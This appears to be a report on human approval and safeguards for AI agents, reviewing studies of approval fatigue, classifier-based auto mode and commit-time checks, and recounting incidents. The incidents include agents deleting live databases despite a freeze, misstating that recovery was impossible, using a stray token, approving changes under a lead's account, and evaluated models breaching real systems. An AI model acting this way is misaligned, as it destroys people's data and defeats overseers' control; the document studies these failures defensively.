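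Across the ten tasks, CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered, which left the final result wrong. The agents used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger one might make fewer such mistakes.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a stricter system for shared files. If a file that the agent relied on has changed, the software rejects the agent's edit and returns the current text, the differences and a list of whatever else is out of date. This system suits approval better because the agent revises its plan before anything goes live, and the reviewer could use the same list of differences.

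### When the agent repairs an approved plan

Lyu and colleagues don't discuss human approval, but their method creates a problem for it. If a reviewer approves agent B's canary and the notice about geo arrives a minute later, agent B changes the version, and the company now has a canary that nobody approved. The repair is an improvement in this case, but it might not be after a misjudged notice.

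If every repair counted as a new request, people would have to review repeatedly, as they do when approvals go stale on busy data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a new call may not need a new approval if it stays within the scope of the earlier decision. The wording of the approval then matters, as it does for conditional approvals of refunds. Agent B's repair is covered if the reviewer approved "a canary that runs the same version as geo", but not if the reviewer approved one named version.

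The agent shouldn't decide whether its own repair is within scope. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes that the service making the change check the approval at commit. The approval must still be in force, cover the exact change, and rest on facts that are still true. A standing permission can meet this test if the approval system recorded its scope and checks each change against it.

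A single approval has to meet all the conditions. Suppose a reviewer approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the reviewer approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. If software checks each condition separately, the first approval meets the condition of being in force, and the second meets the condition of being for the current version. The software will allow the change, although no valid approval covers version 8. Agents that keep repairing their plans could leave behind many approvals that meet only some of the conditions.

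Similar faults have already reached users. Santos-Grueiro lists 17 security notices from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts had changed, for example when somebody rewrote a script after a person had approved it.

Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on tasks in which an approval could lapse. When notice of the lapse arrived in time, agents running on GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised changes, while those on Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the lapse. In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only the version of the files published all 12 releases whose approval had lapsed. A service that also checked the approval published none, and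 after 11 of the refusals the agent published to a test site it had separate permission to use. A last-minute refusal therefore doesn't have to end the task if somebody has approved a fallback.

As with the refund reserve, the service can check only the facts that somebody has recorded, such as the canary's dependence on geo's version.

Asking for approval later would avoid many of these repairs. CoAgent already holds payments until all earlier agents have committed, and from then on none of them can trigger another repair. If the reviewer decides at that point, only later agents and people working outside the system can still make the approval stale. But agents would wait longer. If ten agents in a row work on the same data and each review takes ten minutes, the last request reaches the reviewer after at least 90 minutes. Reviewing all ten at once would be faster, but some of the approvals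 would have to be repeated.

The canary received no traffic until the next release, so one person could have checked both agents' finished work just before then, without a queue or ten separate reviews. That person would easily have spotted the different versions by looking at geo and the canary side by side.

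## Studies of people who approve agent actions

A reviewer who puts geo and its canary side by side still has to read the two version numbers. The tests of Cordon and Atomix had no human reviewers, so they don't show how carefully people read. That evidence comes from companies that can see what users of their coding agents approve, and from researchers who hide harmful requests among harmless ones and count how many people stop them.

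### What users of Claude Code approve

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

Anthropic published these figures in August to explain why it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a language model called a classifier allows or blocks each action. The company has a commercial interest in the change, because an agent that stops less often gets more work done. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless the user has chosen otherwise.

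An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% deserved a refusal. Users' settings are better evidence than approval rates that people tire of prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

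Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put the approval rate at 93%. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in about five months. People may have paid less attention, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either rate.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

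To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. The testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110. If testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

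This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands in routine prompts, but it is a limited comparison with the classifier. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner and may have been less careful from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

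Anthropic also used a language model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database.

However, users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review as well as the classifier does.

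### Why people reject more plans than prompts

The gap between 3% of prompts and 39% of plans may mean that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, which would favour one approval for the whole billing task over 120 separate ones. But the gap could also arise only because a plan contains more to object to.

Suppose that a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step and rejects a plan if any step seems wrong. The chance of rejecting a plan with n steps is then:

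1 − 0.97ⁿ

This is about 17% for six steps, the median in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, and 39% for 16 steps. Depending on how long the plans were, their length could explain some or all of the gap.

Users may also reject a plan simply because they have thought of a better approach. Changing course is easy at that stage because the agent hasn't done the work yet. Refusing a command halfway through a task is more disruptive, and most commands are routine. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or how many harmful steps they caught.

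Independent work on plans and milestones mostly shows what developers prefer. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research suggesting that experienced developers control agents by approving plans and testing results, not by reading every line. They may have to, since one developer in another study the paper cites said that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

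None of these studies ran a direct test, which would put the same harmful step in a permission prompt, a plan and a list of finished changes and compare how many people stopped it in each. Even when people read a plan carefully, it gives limited protection because agents often depart from their plans.

### What the prompt shows

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in earlier steps, as with the Slack message in Cordon's example. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it to the auditor, an approved recipient.

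Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each person decided on six harmless and six harmful requests:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
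| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement gave no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

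Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, reviewing the 120 requests in the billing task would take about 66 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for the short descriptions. Even the short descriptions took longer to judge than the 12 or 13 seconds of approval wait in Cordon's tests.

Many real prompts show less than these volunteers saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 31 of them to uninformative approval prompts. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

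*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people through 71 cases in which an agent's program contained a defect that produced no error message. In one task, they had to notice that the refund logic was wrong, get it corrected and check the new version. Some people failed even after seeing evidence of a defect.

### Fewer prompts without better decisions

If fatigue were the main problem, removing routine prompts should improve the remaining decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a relevant experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions during a day of travel. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

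One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the person. The last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Actions outside those four kinds ran automatically.

| | Every action | Filtered by a model | Standing rules |
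|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

With the filter, people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, yet they approved slightly more of the overreaching actions. The increase in approvals could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts helped. But the session was short, so fatigue may not have had time to develop.

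Standing rules worked worst because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan added participants to this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Some of the overreach was probably welcome. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that call, people approved 32% of the overreach when they saw every action and 40% with the filter. They also weren't risking their own money or privacy.

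How often harmful requests appear may matter more than the number of prompts. In Anthropic's test, where each session contained only one dangerous command, testers stopped 13.6% of them. Volunteers in the other study stopped 45% of the harmful requests when half of all requests were harmful, even with the short description. The studies differed in many other ways, but people probably check more carefully when they expect to find harmful requests. Ordinary work is more like Anthropic's test, with long stretches of harmless requests.

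### Developers who check code but not actions

A person can review an agent's output carefully and still pay little attention to its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that could be due to chance.

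Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. People who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

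Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new text side by side, were less likely to approve actions without close review in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This doesn't prove that diffs make developers more careful, since careful developers may be more likely to open them. The survey also relied on developers' memories and did not check their answers against logs.

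### Tying an approval to the action

A reviewer's careful decision doesn't help if the agent can act without it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study at a financial technology startup, which required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. For 71 of the next 263 changes, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a way to make the final action depend on a recorded approval. A program called the commit adapter holds the action's password or key, which the agent cannot access. When a reviewer decides, the software adds a record to a ledger, a log that nobody can rewrite. The record contains the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity, the version of the company's approval policy and a fingerprint of what the reviewer approved.

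For the billing task, the adapter would hold the key to the payment provider and check four conditions before issuing any refunds:

1. **The path:** The task must have passed through the approval that the policy requires for the route it took. If a closed card leads the agent to credit the customer's account instead, an approval for card refunds may not count.
2. **The policy and ledger:** The decision must rest on the policy version and the ledger contents that the software fixed when the task began.
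3. **The artifact:** The list of refunds must be exactly the one that the reviewer approved. If the reviewer corrected 900 euros to 90, the adapter accepts only the corrected list.
4. **Reuse or automation:** If an earlier decision or an automatic rule replaced a new review, it must meet the policy's conditions for doing so.

If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the provider's reply gets lost, the adapter retries with an idempotency key calculated from the approval record, so the agent can't change the key between attempts.

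The company must also keep the agent out of the reviewer's account. Otherwise, the agent could submit its own approval, as happened at the startup, and the record would look valid. None of the four checks compares the list with the live billing table, so the approval could still be stale.

A valid record shows that a reviewer, or a rule used in place of one, approved a particular list under a particular policy. The decision may still be wrong, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, and the reviewer may not have read the evidence.

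### Reusing an old approval

The ledger could also save reviewers from deciding the same question twice. If the same situation recurs under the same policy, the software can copy the earlier decision into a new record. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried this on 271,035 records of decisions about code changes written by agents, machine translations for Wikipedia, and writing suggestions. They processed the records in order, reused an earlier decision wherever the situation matched, and compared it with what the person had decided in the later case.

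| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreements, as a share of all records | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Disagreements, as a share of avoided reviews | About 4% | About 32% | About 38% |

The last row shows the risk most clearly. When the software reused an approval for a writing suggestion, the person had decided differently more than a third of the time. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because the earlier decision may have been better, but a rate this high makes reuse hard to justify for anything important.

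Whether an old approval applies depends on what counts as the same situation. For code, the repository, the change and the test results all had to match, which rarely happened. For translations, only the original text and the languages had to match, and for writing suggestions, only the preceding text and the type of request. The new wording did not have to match in either case, so an old approval could cover text that nobody had read. This may explain some of the disagreements.

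An automatic rule for short, low-risk translations raised the share of avoided reviews from 16.8% to 25.0%, but people had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it added. The ledger helped Bindschaedler and colleagues trace these disagreements to the rule. They had no working approval system to compare with, and the old records didn't show that the reviewers had the right authority, so a real system might reuse fewer decisions.

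Reusing an earlier approval would be particularly risky in the billing task, because a second request to refund the same customer 90 euros is more likely to be a duplicate than a new case that the approval should cover. The system would have to match the current state of the customer's account as well as the request, and the first refund has changed that state.

### Letting a classifier decide

One response to weak human review is to let software make most of the decisions. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March, the agent could freely read files and edit those in its own project, while most other actions went to a classifier for approval. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't lead it to approve a bad command.

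In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of shared code.

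Anthropic also commissioned a test of hidden malicious instructions, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed some actions it should have stopped.

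A command's text may also not show what the command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool would delete or overwrite a protected file. Without approval, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. They used a different model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design and not Anthropic's exact product.

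Caper runs each command in an isolated copy, records what changes, and asks a language model whether the changes fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm. In otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool, Caper blocked 1.0%, while the same model blocked 61.8% when it had to predict the effects. The benefit was much clearer than in the trial runs that Zhao and colleagues tested. Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds. It can't roll back a refund or an email.

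People can still handle what the classifier blocks. When it blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent usually looks for a safer method. The user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Gomes and McPeak describe a similar design for the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

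Sending every blocked action to a person could let more dangerous actions through. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier performs as it did in March. It stops about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five of every six requests the person sees are false alarms. If the person then approved 46% of the dangerous requests, the rate at which people in Yan's filtered group approved overreach, only about 45% of the dangerous actions would stay blocked, instead of 83%. For the most serious actions, Anthropic therefore uses blocks that the classifier can't lift. A user who wants to send company secrets elsewhere has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

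### Saving people for the decisions that matter

The other response is to ask people less often and at better moments. Product data suggest that few actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. The model labeled 0.8% of the calls as irreversible and 73% as showing signs of some human involvement, although Anthropic considers the 73% an upper bound.

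Tasks differ widely from this average. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents often read and edit files they can restore. In the billing task, the 40 emails make up a third of the agent's calls. The classification also treated each call separately, so it could miss a harmless-looking step that completes a harmful sequence. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, a rule based on reversibility still produced about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run.

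Experienced Claude Code users rely less on individual approvals. New users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting is mainly useful when the user can still undo the work.

People who reserve some approvals for themselves often choose actions that affect others or are hard to undo. Among the customers in Vorwerck's article, one manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, and one engineer checks every code review before it goes to a colleague. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared about whether an action matched their request and whether they could undo it.

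These findings support placing a single review just before the first refund in the billing task, as the theory of sagas suggested. The software could also warn the reviewer if any refund on the list exceeds the original overcharge.

The company could also test its own reviewers. While the refunds are still waiting, software could add an obviously wrong one to the list, record whether the reviewer notices it, and remove it before anything reaches the provider. This would be a safe version of Anthropic's test, done on real work. If the reviewers missed most of the planted errors, the company would know its approval step offered little protection.

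## Reported accidents and what each pattern would have stopped

A planted error can show whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether an agent would have asked for their approval. In four well-documented accidents, a coding agent destroyed a live database and nobody knowingly approved the deletion. Most of the data was recovered each time, but in two cases only because the hosting provider held a copy that the customer couldn't see.

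### An instruction to change nothing

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a service that hosts apps and supplies an agent to write them. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which quotes an article in the magazine Fast Company, Replit hosted both the app and its database, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. He had declared a freeze on changes, and Tom's Hardware quotes his instruction that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still deleted the live database, erasing, by its own count, the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

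Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). This approval point existed only in the agent's instructions, and no software enforced it. If Replit had kept the agent's changes in a separate copy until Lemkin approved them, the agent would have damaged only the copy when it ignored the instruction.

The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes, and Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried it and got his data back. After an accident, people should check the provider's documentation before believing an agent about what they can recover. But rolling back, like restoring any earlier copy, discards later work.

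### A deletion list that nobody read

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev, who blogs as alexeyondata, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he added the site to an existing Terraform configuration. The same configuration managed the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The evening then went as follows:

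1. Terraform's state file, its record of what already exists, was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run. Some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to find and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one.
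4. The agent announced that deleting the duplicates with `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". That command deletes everything in the state file, which now described the course platform.

The deletion removed the database, network, servers and automatic snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that didn't appear in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

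A dry run would probably have prevented this. Terraform can list what a destroy command would delete, and the list would have included the course database. Grigorev had stopped the earlier run when he saw a list that made no sense, but he let the deletion go ahead after reading a plausible sentence from the agent. This is only one case, but it fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that people approve fewer harmful requests when they see more than a short description.

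A saved plan would have added another safeguard. If Grigorev had approved a saved plan to delete the duplicates, Terraform would almost certainly have rejected that plan after the agent swapped the state files, because the two files would have had different lineages.

Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and software restores one every night to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, although he notes that someone can still disable it from the command line. An agent with the same permissions could also disable it.

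### A key in an unrelated file

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the company's systems. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting provider Railway.

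To do this, the agent looked for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single request with this token took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the live database. The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Stripe, the payment provider, was also still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the database. A database snapshot alone can't prevent a restore from creating this kind of mismatch with another system.

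Railway later recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up their own.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane had created it to manage web domains and says that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Crane also says that Railway tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If PocketOS needed it to manage the domains of its live service, a token limited to the live environment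 could still have deleted the live volume, unless Railway also limited which operations the token allowed.

In either account, the agent had a key that let it skip any approval step. The agent's instructions in Cursor prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's dashboard let people review changes before they took effect and held deletions for 48 hours, but Railway's API, the interface for programs, deleted the volume immediately. Guarded commits avoid this problem by keeping such keys away from the agent.

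### A comparison that emptied the database

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent reported, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Antipov (2026) quotes this report in the title of *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, which retells the developer's Reddit post.

The agent was using Prisma, a program that manages the structure of a database, and ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties a "shadow" database and rebuilds it from a folder of recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow.

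Prisma reset all 22 tables. The folder was out of date, so two tables missing from it disappeared completely. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Most of the information survived in backups and other sources, but the developer had to rebuild and refill part of the site.

A reviewer could easily have approved this command, because it was called `prisma migrate diff` and its purpose was to report a difference. It was a kind of dry run, made dangerous by one address. Trying it in a sandbox first would have helped only if the sandbox couldn't reach the live database. Otherwise, the trial would have erased the data. Cordon blocks network access by default, so the command would have failed there. A database account without permission to delete tables would also have stopped it.

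### Which protection fits which accident

No single protection would clearly have worked in all four cases:

| Case | Dry run that lists deletions | 48-hour delay on deleting disks | Copy the agent can't delete | Second step at the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Only if the agent couldn't skip it | Depends on how the agent deleted the data | Yes, for recovery | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes | Yes, if it also covered the snapshots | Yes, for recovery | Only if the request named the course database |
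| PocketOS | Only if the agent couldn't skip it | Yes | Yes, for recovery | Yes |
| Prisma comparison | Only if the trial couldn't reach the live data | No, because the disk remained | Yes, for recovery | Yes, if it covered deleting tables |

In the DataTalks.Club case, Grigorev was expecting a deletion, so he would probably have answered yes to a bare "Are you sure?". Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message or an email. An agent can type a name, so a text message works better if the agent has no access to the phone.

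A dry run should count deletions as well as list them. Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Willison, 2025). The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory, and a reviewer can easily overlook it. A preview showing the number of files in each of the four directories would make the mistake much harder to miss. Software can also stop a deletion above a set size, as Cordon does.

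Watching the agent and stopping it by hand is too slow. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. That is about 468 files a second, so a user who reacted in ten seconds would have lost nearly 4,700. The developer has since removed the post, which makes this weak evidence about the agent, but the speed is plausible for any deletion command.

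Copies outside the agent's reach would have allowed recovery in every case, up to the time of the last copy. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, one action deleted the data and all the backups that the customer could see. Both recovered from copies that the provider controlled and that they hadn't known about. A company can arrange the same protection by keeping backups in a separate account whose keys the agent never holds. But backups don't add an approval step before a deletion, so they don't prevent the disruption that follows. DataTalks.Club was down for about a day, and PocketOS's customers spent their Saturday reconstructing bookings.

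### What a 48-hour delay does

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that deleting a volume through the API now takes 48 hours, as it already did through the dashboard. Railway emails the customer a link to cancel the deletion. A support reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) says neither the customer nor Railway's staff can shorten the wait.

Delaying deletion protects the volume better than a confirmation prompt, because even an agent with the most powerful token can't remove it immediately. But the delay doesn't protect the data inside the volume, so an agent with the database password could still delete every table.

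Under Railway's rule, a deletion also goes ahead unless somebody cancels it during the delay, whereas two-phase commit can treat a missing reply as a refusal. Railway's rule works well when people notice a loss quickly, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But if an agent deletes an archive at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and nobody needs the archive or reads the email until Monday, the 48 hours will have ended on Sunday afternoon. For data that people seldom use, the provider could keep the volume until a person confirms its removal.

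Delaying a deletion can confuse whoever requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a customer saw the volume still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more drastic way to delete the volume. As with a queued email, the reply should make clear that the deletion is still pending and give the time when the volume will disappear.

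Checking what a pending deletion will remove can also be difficult. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer attached a volume that was awaiting deletion but couldn't open its files. A reviewer who can't remember what a volume contains may have to cancel the deletion to find out.

### When the test environment is real

The agents at PocketOS and in the Prisma case both treated something live as a test system. The people in charge of a series of cybersecurity tests made the same mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' systems and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner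 that built the tests, the internet connection was open, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in its alignment assessment of the tests.

These exercises were meant to work like a dry run, with realistic actions and no lasting effects. Anthropic had left out the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released products to measure what the models could do, which is reasonable in a sealed environment. When the isolation failed, those safeguards were missing too, and nobody was reviewing the actions because nobody expected them to have real effects.

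A company can't count on the agent to notice that the isolation has failed. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After closer analysis, it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When Anthropic reran parts of that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

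Whoever runs a trial should therefore test its isolation before the agent starts. Software could try to reach the internet and the live database from inside the trial environment, and cancel the run if either attempt succeeds. Anthropic says checking every possible route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the fault. The trial should also use passwords that don't work on the live system. The Prisma command would then have failed even with the wrong address and an open network.

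### What accident reports can't show

Some reported accidents may not have involved an agent's mistake. In October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by sources of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had erased a finished season of a reality show. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that an investigation by the broadcaster, TV4, had found human error and no AI involvement. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the launch moved to 2027. A tested backup would have helped no matter who or what deleted the files.

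Amazon disputes another case. The Standard reports that sources told the Financial Times that the company's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, and that a system customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon calls the event brief and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. The Stack quotes a spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. These accounts could both be true, since an agent may choose a bad action that a person has given it permission to take. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

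Corrections don't always reach the records that people later consult. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The agents' own explanations also need caution, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that isn't the reason it acted. Crane published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what its models said they believed.

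Even accurate reports are a poor guide to how often each protection works. People write about a deleted database, but rarely about a deletion that a reviewer refused. If reviewers stop 990 of 1,000 disastrous deletions that agents propose, the public may hear only about the other ten and conclude that approval is useless. Deletions are also easier to notice than many other errors. None of the four database accidents began with a wrong payment or email, but this doesn't mean that agents seldom make such mistakes.

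Anthropic's July review is unusual because it gives the number of test runs examined. Six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, since the models had instructions to attack and lacked the usual safeguards. The review also missed the fourth incident, which brought the number of runs with unauthorised access to seven. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the intrusion, so some accidents probably go unreported because nobody detects them.

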